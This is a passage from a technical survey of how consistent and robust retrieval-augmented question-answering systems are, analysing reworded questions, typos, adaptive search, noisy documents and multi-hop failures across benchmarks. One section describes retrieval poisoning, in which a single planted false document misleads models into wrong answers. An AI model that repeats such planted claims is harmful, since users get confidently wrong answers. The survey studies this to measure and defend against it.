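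ELI5 has the lowest BLEU score with both models. Llama's end-to-end score is 8.6 on ELI5, compared with 27.9 on MuSiQue and 53.0 on TriviaQA. But two explanations rarely share much phrasing even when they agree, and the ELI5 score was only 15.1 even with identical documents. The evidence supports a firm ranking only among the short-answer benchmarks, where TriviaQA ranks first and MuSiQue last with both models and both measures.

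The researchers also tested Qwen on ELI5 with some randomness in its word choice, as many chatbots have. End-to-end consistency was 37.7% at a moderate setting and 34.0% at a higher one, close to the 35.3% without randomness. Random word choice apparently added little variation beyond what rewording the questions had already caused. The share of answers judged correct was less stable, rising from 38% without randomness to 52% at the moderate setting. A single accuracy figure for ELI5 may therefore depend considerably on the randomness setting, which has little to do with retrieval.

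### The same accuracy from different answers

Rewording the questions changed individual answers but barely changed average accuracy. The table shows Llama's scores, measured by relaxed match for short answers and by an LLM judge for long ones. For the last column, the system answered the reworded questions using the documents retrieved for the original questions.

| Benchmark | Original question | Reworded | Reworded, original documents |
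|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| HotpotQA | 42.0 | 42.4 | 39.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.0 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 12.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| ELI5 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 61.0 | 58.8 | 57.9 |

Rewording questions can change many of a system's answers without changing its accuracy, because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose a system answers 42 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly. After a rewording, it gets eight of those wrong but eight others right, so its accuracy is still 42%. Another 20 questions may go from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer, which lowers consistency but doesn't affect accuracy. On ELI5, a system can also replace one correct explanation with another.

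A company that looks only at average accuracy would therefore miss the problem. Its users get no fewer right answers overall, but whether a particular user gets one depends partly on how they phrase the question. A system can also benefit from this variation by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the results. *CQC-RAG* (2026) describes such a method, which raised exact match over plain RAG by about 10 points on TriviaQA and 20 on MuSiQue.

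### When a change of documents matters

Averages for whole benchmarks could hide a link between documents and answers, so the researchers also sorted the Natural Questions items by how much their retrieved documents overlapped. These are the results for Llama:

| Document overlap | Share of questions | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31% | 41.5 | 67.0 | 25.5 |
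| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | 54.0 | 68.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24% | 64.9 | 69.2 | 4.3 |

Fixing the documents raised agreement by 25.5 points when the rewordings had retrieved mostly different documents, but by only 4.3 when they had retrieved mostly the same ones. The change of documents is a more likely cause than vagueness in the low-overlap questions. Vaguer questions should also have produced more varied answers with fixed documents, but generator consistency was almost the same in all three groups. If the sample had about 100 questions, the top and bottom groups contain only about 24 and 31, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

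Overlap therefore matters within Natural Questions, but it does not explain the differences between benchmarks. How much a changed document lowers agreement depends on the question. TriviaQA, MuSiQue and Natural Questions have similar overlap, between 32% and 39%, but separate searches lowered agreement by 10.7 points on TriviaQA, 15.0 on Natural Questions and 21.5 on MuSiQue. Another passage can often supply the same trivia fact, while a multi-hop question may depend on one particular article. The researchers did not sort MuSiQue's questions by overlap, which would have tested this directly.

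An earlier experiment also found that retrieval was only part of the cause. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) had Atlas, a small retrieval-augmented model, fill in the blanks in statements by choosing from a fixed list of possible answers. Two of the statements were "Anne Redpath passed away in …" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in …".

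With 20 retrieved passages, Atlas gave matching answers to 74% of the pairs, and to 60% without them. Its accuracy was 80% with passages and 41% without. LLaMA, which does not use retrieval and has nearly 200 times as many parameters, gave matching answers to 71% of the pairs. Retrieval made Atlas's answers more consistent overall, even though it added a new source of variation. But Atlas answered every wording correctly for only 42% of the facts, about half its overall accuracy of 80%.

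Hagström and colleagues then gave all wordings of a statement the same passages. The effect depended on which passages they chose:

| Passages | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A separate search for each wording | 74% | 80% |
| The same relevant passages | 79% | 80% |
| The same passages about another subject | 61% | 42% |
| The same random passages | 58% | 42% |

Giving Atlas the same passages for each wording of a question helped only if the passages were relevant. With irrelevant passages, it did about as well as with none, presumably because it relied on what it had learned in training. Even with the same relevant passages, Atlas gave different answers for 21% of the pairs of wordings. Awkward language was part of the cause, as the models were less consistent when a template produced a phrase such as "died at Edinburgh". Each question asked for a single fact, so the five-point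 gain from using the same passages is weak evidence of how much multi-hop questions would gain.

### Typos, padding and vague wording

Real questions also contain mistakes and unnecessary words. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) took about 300 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, such as "when does the cannes film festival take place". They altered each question in five ways and made five versions of every alteration.

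GPT-4o wrote three of the alterations. The formal version was "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?", and the ambiguous one was "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" A padded version asked for the dates and then described the festival at length, mentioning filmmakers from all over the globe and the picturesque city of Cannes. For the other two, a program put typing errors, such as "takr" for "take", into 10% or 25% of the words.

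The table shows what percentage of the gold passages appeared among the top five results. The dense retriever is an embedding model called BGE.

| Wording | Natural Questions, dense | HotpotQA, dense | Natural Questions, BM25 | HotpotQA, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 71.8 | 35.9 | 60.8 |
| Formal | 61.7 | 69.3 | 32.8 | 54.2 |
| Padded | 55.1 | 66.9 | 23.6 | 44.7 |
| Ambiguous | 51.6 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 49.4 |
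| Typos in 10% of words | 50.0 | 62.9 | 25.9 | 54.3 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 34.4 | 47.8 | 17.1 | 41.9 |

Padding lowered BM25's score more than the dense retriever's, because the extra words match irrelevant passages. Perçin and colleagues conclude that BM25 withstands typos better than dense search. As a share of the original score, however, BM25's advantage is slight on HotpotQA, and on Natural Questions it did worse with the heavier typos, losing 52% while the dense retriever lost 47%.

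With dense search, the multi-hop benchmark HotpotQA appears more robust than Natural Questions, possibly because of the way this measure counts passages. The heavier typos cut the score by a third on HotpotQA and by almost half on Natural Questions. But a HotpotQA question needs two passages, and the measure gives half credit for finding one. If the searches for the two passages succeeded independently, the heavier typos would cut the chance of finding both from 52% to 23%, a loss of 56%. The same calculation for the ambiguous wording gives a loss of about 20%, equal to the loss on Natural Questions.

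To isolate the generator, Perçin and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with only the gold passages and then with none. Typos did much more harm when the models had no passages. With the gold passages, the models mostly recovered, especially from the lighter typos, perhaps because the text contained the correct spelling. Ambiguity lowered accuracy in both conditions. Part of this drop is due to the questions themselves, since the researchers instructed GPT-4o to make them unclear, and "When might the festival be held?" invites a less definite answer.

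They also calculated how strongly changes in the complete system's accuracy correlated with changes in each part. For Llama-3.1-8B with dense search on Natural Questions, the correlation with retrieval was between 0.27 and 0.40 for all five alterations, while the correlation with the generator's accuracy on gold passages was never above 0.15. Retrieval was the better predictor, though a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

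On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, typos still acted mainly through retrieval, but padding and ambiguity correlated more with the generator (0.35 and 0.33) than with retrieval (0.05 and 0.15). Which part fails can thus depend on the subject and the kind of alteration. Perçin and colleagues did not publish these correlations for HotpotQA, so their results do not show which part fails on multi-hop questions.

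### Systems that decide when to search

All these systems search once per question. An adaptive system chooses whether to search and what to search for, and it can search again after processing the results. This should help with chained questions, but it also means that rewording the question can affect more decisions.

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two such systems on 500 questions from each of six benchmarks. A language model or a program altered each question in six ways, and people rewrote 100 questions from each benchmark. The table shows how often the system's answer contained the reference answer when QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote its own search queries using the Search-o1 method. The last column gives the loss from spelling errors as a share of the original score.

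| Benchmark | Original | As a command | Human rewrite | Spelling errors | Share lost to spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.2 | 58.6 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 14% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.2 | 63.7 | 57.5 | 49.0 | 21% |
| MuSiQue | 33.8 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 29% |

Turning a question into a command ("Name the child of the director …") made little difference on the multi-hop benchmarks. This fits the earlier finding that clean rewordings leave average accuracy almost unchanged. The spelling errors were much more severe, with one question beginning "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri". They reduced the score by a larger proportion on every multi-hop benchmark than on TriviaQA.

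The chain argument predicts something similar. If errors reduce the success of a single lookup by 7%, they should reduce the success of a two-hop chain by 14%, which matches the loss on HotpotQA, and that of a four-hop chain by 25%. The losses on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are larger than 25%. However, spelling errors also lowered the system's score by 24% on SQuAD, whose questions need only one lookup. The small loss on TriviaQA may therefore be due as much to the model's memory and the abundance of suitable passages as to the number of hops.

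Jang and colleagues also measured how much answers varied across versions of a question by comparing the answers' embeddings. For Llama-3.1-8B with a single round of BM25 search, the average distance between answers was 0.33 on TriviaQA, 0.43 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.50 on HotpotQA and 0.59 on MuSiQue. The datasets fall in the same order in the table of judged consistency for Llama, although those results come from a different retriever, different rewordings and a different measure.

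With QwQ and Search-o1, the distance on MuSiQue fell to 0.42, close to the 0.40 on TriviaQA. A stronger model that searches in rounds may therefore remove most of the difference in consistency, although QwQ with Search-o1 still answered only a third of MuSiQue questions correctly. The study's figures for Natural Questions are less trustworthy. One system's answers had a similarity of exactly 1.000 under four alterations, which would mean they never changed, but its reported accuracy changed.

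Human rewrites often lowered accuracy as much as spelling errors did. They were shorter than the other versions, and their wording was less predictable to the models. The 12 people who wrote them knew the reference answer and had to keep it valid, but their instructions let them omit information, so some of the lost accuracy may come from missing clues. All 12 were researchers familiar with language models, so other users might phrase questions differently.

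On some benchmarks, at least one of two human rewrites changed QwQ's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Randomness in word choice was not the main cause, because the rate on SQuAD was about 45% even when the model always chose the most probable word. The number of searches varied more on multi-hop questions. The six machine-made alterations changed it by about 80% on average on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by about a third on SQuAD.

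One question was whether the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* was born earlier. After a person reworded it clumsily, the system's first two searches, one for each director, barely changed. The third search was no longer for a birth year, and the fourth was for a Korean director, although *Harvest* is an Ethiopian film. Neither of these last two searches found a gold document, though both of the corresponding searches for the original question had.

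Across the human rewrites, searches that were less similar to the original ones returned more different documents, with a correlation of −0.75 between search similarity and document divergence. Search similarity correlated less strongly with failing to find a gold document (−0.35), and the correlation between those failures and the change in accuracy was only −0.20. Many changes in the searches and retrieved documents evidently did not affect whether the final answer was right. The system may have found the fact in another document, used what the model learned in training, or been wrong with the original wording too.

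### When the new wording leaves something out

Users have more details to leave out when they ask long-form questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. They first collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had rephrased a question after reading an agent's answer. In 176 of these cases, the final version added information missing from the first, most often a limit such as a time period, place or population.

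Wen and colleagues then removed details of this kind from benchmark questions that call for long answers. For instance, in a question about painkillers and the risk of bleeding in the brain, they replaced "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers" and "COX-2" with "enzyme". An LLM judge graded the answers by how well they met the needs expressed in the complete question.

The answers met those needs less well, even when only one important detail was missing, but the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. When every kind of detail was missing, the share of citations that supported their claims fell by about two percentage points for an agent built on GPT-5.4, which was not statistically significant. The share did not fall for DR Tulu, a smaller open model.

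This test differs from rewording because the shorter question is less specific, so a different answer may be reasonable. It still shows that checking citations would not reveal the problem, since an answer about pain relievers in general can cite its sources correctly and be of little use to someone who wanted to know about one class of drug. The agents often failed to detect that information was missing, and when they did detect it, they often continued without asking the user.

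## Experiments that change the retrieved documents

The same question can get different answers if the retrieved documents change, for example because a company adds pages to its collection, switches to another embedding model or raises the number of documents per question from five to 20. To study such changes, researchers keep the question fixed and vary what the generator receives. Some use only documents that a real retriever returned and vary their number and order. Others delete the answer from the documents, plant a false one or insert unrelated text.

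### Three measures of retrieval robustness

Retrieval robustness is how far answers hold up when the number or order of retrieved documents changes. Let s(q, k, o) be the score of the answer to question q with k documents in order o, and let s(q, 0) be the score without any documents. A perfectly robust system would always meet three conditions:

$$s(q,k,o) \ge s(q,0), \qquad s(q,k,o) \ge s(q,j,o) \ \text{ for } j < k, \qquad s(q,k,o) = s(q,k,o').$$

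The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the model answers at least as well with retrieval as without it. Size robustness measures how well a system avoids getting worse when it receives more documents. Order robustness measures how little the score changes when the same documents appear in a different order.

Take the HotpotQA question about the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before *Apple* came out. Suppose a model gives the right answer, Malfunkshun, from memory, and then answers again with 5, 10 and 25 documents in three orders:

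| Documents | Best match first | Best match last | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right | Right | Right |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 25 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Six of the nine answers are as good as the answer from memory, so the no-degradation rate is 67%. When the best match comes first, going from 5 to 10 documents doesn't make the answer worse, but going from 10 to 25 does. The order of the documents makes a difference with 10 and 25 documents but not with 5.

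Order can matter partly because language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. But extra documents do not always distract the model. Samanta's dissertation, which studies both effects on ELI5, notes earlier evidence that adding unrelated documents can improve answers. That evidence comes from questions whose answers are short extracts from a text.

None of the three measures requires a correct answer, so a model that answered "Green River" every time, with and without documents, would get a perfect score on all of them.

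### What happens with ordinary search results

Researchers have applied these measures to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,891 questions from five datasets. The models received between 5 and 100 documents from two retrievers, in three orders. Across all five datasets combined, every model scored above 75% on each measure.

The remaining failures still lower accuracy considerably. If an added document had never made an answer worse, GPT-5 would have scored 8 points higher and the much smaller Qwen-4B 15 points higher. Part of that gain probably can't be achieved, because some of the right answers lost when documents were added may have been lucky guesses.

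On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, robustness dropped for the Qwen and GPT models with reasoning switched off. This fits earlier evidence that models combine facts better when they write out their reasoning. Robustness also dropped markedly on WixQA, a long-form set of customer-support questions about the website builder Wix.

Small models can do worse with more documents even when a question needs only one lookup. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested FLAN-T5-base, a small, fairly old model, on 500 questions from SQuAD. The search found the source passage for 73% of questions when it retrieved two chunks and for 83% when it retrieved five. Token F1 rose from 51 with two chunks to 54 with three, then fell to 43 with five.

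The extra text may have confused the model, but a simpler possibility is that some of the longest prompts lost the question. Muthyam's set-up put the question after the documents and cut off prompts at 512 tokens, and prompts with five chunks averaged 470 tokens. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this failure should not affect them.

### Why a hard question can look robust

The WixQA result seems to conflict with the experiments on reworded questions, in which MuSiQue was the least stable of the short-answer benchmarks and often less stable than ELI5. Part of the conflict comes from how the robustness measures work.

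When answers score either right or wrong, retrieval can only make an answer worse if the model would have been right without it. If a₀ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly from memory, then

$$\text{no-degradation rate} \ge 1 - a_0 .$$

In the *Hi-Q* tests, GPT-4o-mini knew 13.1% of the MuSiQue answers and 29.4% of the HotpotQA answers. Even if retrieval had made it get every one of these wrong, its no-degradation rate would have been 86.9% on MuSiQue and 70.6% on HotpotQA, so the harder benchmark has the higher minimum.

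Dividing the failures by a₀ gives a fairer figure, the share of known answers that the model gets wrong after retrieval. If GPT-4o-mini had a no-degradation rate of 95% on both benchmarks, it would have lost 38% of the answers it knew on MuSiQue but only 17% on HotpotQA.

The other two measures have the same weakness. With five chunks, the plain Llama system described earlier answered 12% of MuSiQue questions correctly by relaxed match, so adding more chunks could lower the score on at most those 12%. A question that a system gets wrong in every order also counts as unaffected by order.

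The rewording experiments compared answers with one another, so they counted a change from one wrong answer to another as an inconsistency. A robustness measure based on scores ignores such changes. A system can therefore score high on robustness and low on consistency for the same multi-hop questions.

### Why a long answer can look fragile

The bias is in the opposite direction on WixQA. The short-answer datasets score each answer as right or wrong, but WixQA uses ROUGE-2 recall, which changes with almost any change in wording.

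If the reference contains 60 word pairs, an answer written from five documents that includes 12 of them scores 20%. If the model then writes an equally good answer from ten documents that includes 11, the score falls to 18%. The size measure counts this drop as harm from the extra documents, whereas two correct answers to a trivia question would get the same score.

If the extra documents changed only the wording, ROUGE would fall about as often as it rose. Size robustness for a single increase would then be close to 50% on the long answers, compared with 100% on short answers that stayed right or wrong. This should affect the no-degradation rate less, since documents about Wix's menus and settings probably improve most answers by more than a few word pairs.

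The drop on WixQA is therefore evidence of unreliable answers only to the extent that it persists when an LLM judge marks each answer right or wrong. Even then, it could have causes other than length. A model has probably learned less about the settings of one company's product than about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, so it is less able to make up for poor documents.

A long-form system can also appear robust because it ignores its documents, as the ELI5 system of Krishna and colleagues did.

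### What each kind of noise can show

Ordinary search results contain natural noise, such as passages about another person with the same name or articles that cover the subject but not the fact. Experiments with such results show how a system is likely to behave in use and how often it fails, but they are less good at showing why it fails. For example, a question that brings back poor documents may be about an obscure subject, which also makes it harder for the model to answer from memory. Similarly, going from 10 to 25 documents adds distractions, but it may also add a passage that a multi-hop question needs and the first 10 lacked.

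Deliberately damaging the retrieved documents changes one thing at a time, so if accuracy falls after researchers delete the sentence with the answer, the deletion caused the fall. But the size of the fall does not measure how often a real search would miss that sentence. Planted documents are also unlike most of what a retriever finds in Wikipedia or a reputable newspaper, because someone wrote them to mislead a reader about one question.

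### Deleting and rewriting the evidence

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared single-hop and multi-hop questions under several kinds of damage. They used company filings, surveys of national economies and reports on US housing programmes, which a model is less likely to have memorised than Wikipedia. One language model extracted facts from these documents and used them to write questions, and another filtered out unclear or incorrect questions.

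A single-hop question might ask for Luxembourg's inflation rate in 2023. A multi-hop example asks which tax plan would cut the main driver of transport emissions. Answering it requires finding that the main driver is reliance on combustion-engine cars, and then finding the fuel tax that would reduce it. The test used about 3,000 questions of each kind, and roughly three-quarters of the multi-hop questions linked two or three facts in a chain.

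In one test, Zeng and colleagues translated the gold passages into another language and back, which altered the wording but kept the answer. In another, they removed the answer and left the rest. In a third, they replaced the gold passages with the top three results from each of three embedding models.

What counts as a robust answer depends on what the model knows and what the documents contain:

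| | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows it without documents | Right answer | Right answer |
| Model does not know it | Right answer | "No such info" |

Unlike the no-degradation rate, this score gives no credit for being wrong every time. The results for all nine models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Altered question, gold passages | Altered documents | Real search results |
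|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 47.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.7 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 44.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 49.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6 | 49.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.1 | 46.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.3 | 36.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 |

Every model was more robust to typos, synonyms and padding in the question than to altered documents. Zeng and colleagues call documents the weakest point regardless of model, but Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini did even worse with real search results than with altered documents. Model size did not reliably predict robustness. GPT-4.1-nano scored almost 22 points higher than the larger GPT-4.1-mini on real search results, and Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-14B on two of the three tests.

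The prompt probably lowered some of these scores, because it required models to answer strictly from the documents and to write "no such info" if the question was unrelated to them. A model that could have answered correctly from memory would lose the point by following these instructions, since the scoring rule required an answer from memory. The low scores for altered documents may therefore partly reflect models following instructions, which many companies would want from a system that answers from their own files.

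Single-hop questions scored higher than multi-hop questions across most subjects and types of damage, and the difference was larger for smaller models. The finding covers every subject in the abstract but only most subjects in the analysis. It agrees with the chain argument. The test with real search results was especially hard for multi-hop questions because each search returned only three passages, so a three-hop question needed all three to be the right ones, while a single-hop question needed only one.

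However, the scores are not adjusted for each system's accuracy with undamaged documents. Multi-hop answers were less often right than single-hop answers when the documents were damaged, but they may have been less accurate from the start and lost no more accuracy from the damage.

### One false document

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy before and after adding a misleading document to each question's document set. They used 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks, along with the 10 or 20 Wikipedia documents supplied for each question. A language model wrote each added document to be plausible and to support a wrong answer. A plain RAG system then chose the five documents most similar to the question. The table shows exact match in per cent.

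| Model and evidence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, no documents | 16.5 | 20.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B, original documents | 43.9 | 30.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-7B, one false document added | 20.1 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama3-8B, no documents | 18.9 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama3-8B, original documents | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Llama3-8B, one false document added | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
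| Mistral-7B, no documents | 19.6 | 22.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original documents | 36.3 | 29.1 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B, one false document added | 18.5 | 11.2 | 8.2 |

A single false document removed between 40% and 83% of the right answers. With that document, all three models did worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA than they had without any documents, and on HotpotQA they lost most or all of the benefit of retrieval. These losses are far too large to be chance, because with 1,000 questions the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 points.

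Jiang and colleagues argue that multi-hop questions are particularly vulnerable because one false statement can spoil every later step, but their experiment does not test this, since it includes no single-hop benchmark. The losses also do not grow steadily with the number of hops. MuSiQue has the longest chains, but Gemma and Mistral lost a smaller share of their right answers on it (40% and 45%) than on either of the other benchmarks. Only Llama lost its largest share on MuSiQue (83%).

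The false documents may have misled models by stating a final answer directly, which made multi-hop reasoning unnecessary. One HotpotQA question is about the cartoon character in a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney. The right answer is Donald Duck, who became the basis for the University of Oregon's mascot. A planted document named Mickey Mouse instead and described Donald Duck as a popular misconception. A model that relies on this document can answer without combining it with another article. If most of the planted documents were this direct, they would probably do similar harm on trivia questions. To find out whether errors spread from one hop to the next, researchers have to put the false statement at a particular hop.

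A further test suggests that the models could still use the good evidence but couldn't tell which document to trust. Jiang and colleagues added a credibility score to each document in the prompt, giving every Wikipedia document a 10 and the false one a 1. Exact match on HotpotQA rose to 43.1% for Gemma, 48.4% for Llama and 45.1% for Mistral. This brought Gemma and Llama close to their original scores and put Mistral well above its own.

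Perfect credibility labels are not available in practice. When a language model assigned the scores, the three models reached between 33.9% and 38.5% on HotpotQA, so Gemma and Llama recovered only part of what they had lost.

The experiment probably makes an attack look easier than it is in a large collection. The false document competed with only 10 or 20 others for five places, and it probably ranked high because its writer had the question in mind. It would face more competition among 21 million Wikipedia passages, although a document written to match one question might still rank in the top five.

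### Random passages in place of retrieved ones

A false document gives the generator something wrong to repeat, while an unrelated one mainly takes up the space of a useful one. Muthyam tested the milder kind of damage on the SQuAD questions by replacing each retrieved chunk, with a fixed probability, by a random chunk from the collection. These are averages over four set-ups, in per cent:

| Chance of replacement | Source passage retrieved | Exact match | Token F1 |
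|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1 | 42.1 | 54.8 |
| 20% | 63.9 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| 30% | 56.1 | 33.9 | 44.2 |

Accuracy fell gradually. In the set-up with five chunks of 140 tokens each, exact match was 45.4% with no chunks replaced and 38.0% when each chunk had a 20% chance of replacement. At that rate, an average of one chunk in five was replaced, and the system lost about a sixth of its right answers. In the previous experiment, one false document made the systems lose 40% or more of theirs. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a document that supports a wrong answer seems to be much more harmful than an unrelated one.

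The results also fit a simple model in which one passage contains the needed fact. When the chance of replacement rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of keeping that passage falls from 90% to 70%, a relative drop of 22%. In the experiment, the share of questions with the source passage fell by 21% and token F1 fell by 19%.

If each hop depends on one such passage, the same increase in damage should cut the chance of having all the evidence by 40% for two hops and by 63% for four. Muthyam tested only single-hop questions. The loss would probably be smaller in real multi-hop systems because of shortcuts and memory.

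If each of four passages has an independent 30% chance of being replaced, a long answer that takes one point from each would keep 70% of its points on average, but it would keep all four only 24% of the time.

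## Finding the step at which a multi-hop chain fails

A wrong final answer doesn't show which hop failed. To find out, some researchers check whether the documents retrieved at each hop contain the fact that hop needs. Others deliberately disrupt one hop and record what the system does next.

### Success falls at each hop

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) checked every hop of 2,417 MuSiQue questions. In the system it studied, GPT-4.1-mini writes a sub-question, receives three passages from a BM25 search, and then either writes another sub-question or answers. It keeps the passages from earlier hops.

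MuSiQue comes with a correct list of sub-questions for each question, 6,404 sub-questions in all. For each sub-question, the researchers showed an LLM judge the passages collected up to that hop and asked whether they were enough to answer it. In one example from the judge's instructions, the sub-question is where Trey Parker was born, and the passage names him as a co-creator of *South Park* but doesn't give his birthplace, so the verdict should be no. The judge found the passages sufficient at 49.1% of hops. Checking only whether the answer's text appeared in the passages would have given 59.8%.

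| Hop | Hops judged | Passages contain the fact | Product model at 66% per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,417 | 68.5% | 66% |
| 2 | 2,417 | 43.7% | 44% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 30.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 405 | 18.5% | 19% |

The last column applies the product model from the chain argument, with a 66% chance of success at each hop. The 66% was fitted to the data, so only the shape of the decline tests the model, but the model matches the data closely. Part of the match may be luck, because the figures for hops 3 and 4 come only from longer questions, which may be harder from the start. Some MuSiQue questions also branch, so not every hop depends on the one before.

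### Right answers with facts missing

Final answers follow the product model much less closely. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate the judge and flag hops whose passages lack the needed fact. They then counted how often the system answered correctly:

| Flagged hops | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 382 of 556 |
| 1 | 52.9% | 459 of 868 |
| 2 | 44.9% | 310 of 690 |
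| 3 | 38.8% | 99 of 255 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 4 of 47 |

The system correctly answered more than half of the questions with one flagged hop. If every fact were essential and every flag correct, its accuracy on them would have been close to zero. The second and third flags each lowered accuracy by only about 15% of its previous value. Accuracy dropped sharply only when all four hops of a four-hop question were flagged, and there were just 47 such questions, of which the system got four right. About 70% of all correct answers were to questions with at least one flagged hop.

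Some of those flags were mistakes, since the classifier disagreed with the judge on about a fifth of hops. GPT-4.1-mini also presumably knew some of the missing facts from training or reached the answer by a shortcut. It answered 31% of the unflagged questions incorrectly, either because the classifier missed a gap or the model misused facts it had.

### Missing passages and missing facts

A hop can lack the fact it needs because the search missed the gold passage or because the gold passage doesn't state the fact. Mo and colleagues call the second case an extraction failure. In their main count, the gold passage was missing at 30.7% of hops, present without the fact at 27.3%, and present with the fact at 42.0%. They conclude that extraction failures make up 47% of failures at individual hops, so even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of them unfixed.

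A stricter count in the same paper gives a very different result:

| | Main count | Stricter count, hop by hop |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage retrieved, fact present | 2,690 | 2,677 |
| Gold passage retrieved, fact absent | 1,749 | 598 |
| Gold passage not retrieved | 1,962 | 3,129 |

Under the main count, the system retrieved the gold passage at 1,164 more hops than under the stricter count, but the judge found the fact at only 13 of them. For the other retrieved gold passages, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. The difference is probably because the main count includes passages from the whole run, so a hop counts even if the system fetched its passage after the judge's assessment point for that hop. In most of the 1,164 cases, then, the passage probably contained the fact but came too late.

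By the stricter count, extraction failures affect 9.3% of hops and account for 18% of the hops without the needed fact. Mo and colleagues report an extraction failure rate of around 9% at every hop depth, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 27.3%. If the rate is 9% throughout, the share of hops that fail because the passage is missing rises from about 22% at hop 1 to about 72% at hop 4, so failed searches cause almost all of the decline along the chain.

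Extraction failures are rarer on HotpotQA. On 1,000 bridge questions, they affected 3.1% of hops with BM25 and 4.5% with Contriever, a dense retriever. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rate was 2.7% for comparison questions and 16.6% for questions with several dependent steps.

### Errors in the benchmark or the judge

A gold passage is supposed to contain the needed fact, so when the judge marks one as lacking it, either the benchmark or the judge is wrong. In the stricter count, the judge rejected 18% of the gold passages that the system had retrieved. If 18% of all MuSiQue's gold passages really lacked their fact, and these passages were distributed at random, about 41% of the questions would have at least one unsupported hop. That is hard to reconcile with the crowd workers' results. Trivedi and colleagues estimated an upper bound for human token F1 of 88.6 on MuSiQue, almost the same as the 89.0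 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Some of the gaps are probably real. Mo and colleagues give the example of a two-hop MuSiQue question whose second hop requires a character's name that the gold passage doesn't state.

The judge's strictness could explain many of the others. People disagreed with the judge on 16 of 200 hops, and in 12 of these they found the fact where the judge had not. If half of the sample were hops the judge had rejected, 12% of its rejections were wrong. That would be about 390 hops in the full set, many of them probably among the 598. The wording of the sub-questions may also have caused errors. About a third were rewritten from shorthand. For example, "Green ≫ performer" became "Who is the performer of Green?", although several albums have that title.

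Mo and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the facts are absent. First, for 97.7% of the extraction failures on MuSiQue, they found no other passage in the collection that stated the fact. However, one would expect the same result if the benchmark had linked a question to the wrong paragraph. Second, when both BM25 and Contriever retrieved the gold passage, 77% of BM25's extraction failures were also failures with Contriever. But the same kind of judge read the same passage against the same sub-question both times, so it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

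Real document collections also have gaps. For example, a company's files may mention a product without giving its price. MuSiQue's rate of extraction failures does not reliably indicate how common such gaps are.

### Searching again, and the claimed ceiling

Mo and colleagues also tested whether better searches would help. In one test, the system rephrased each sub-question and added three more passages. In another, it fetched 20 candidates, and a second model read each one together with the sub-question and kept the best three, a method called reranking. These are the results on MuSiQue with BM25:

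| Change to the search | Accuracy before | Applied at every hop | Applied only at flagged hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more passages | 51.9% | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Reranking 20 candidates | 51.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% |

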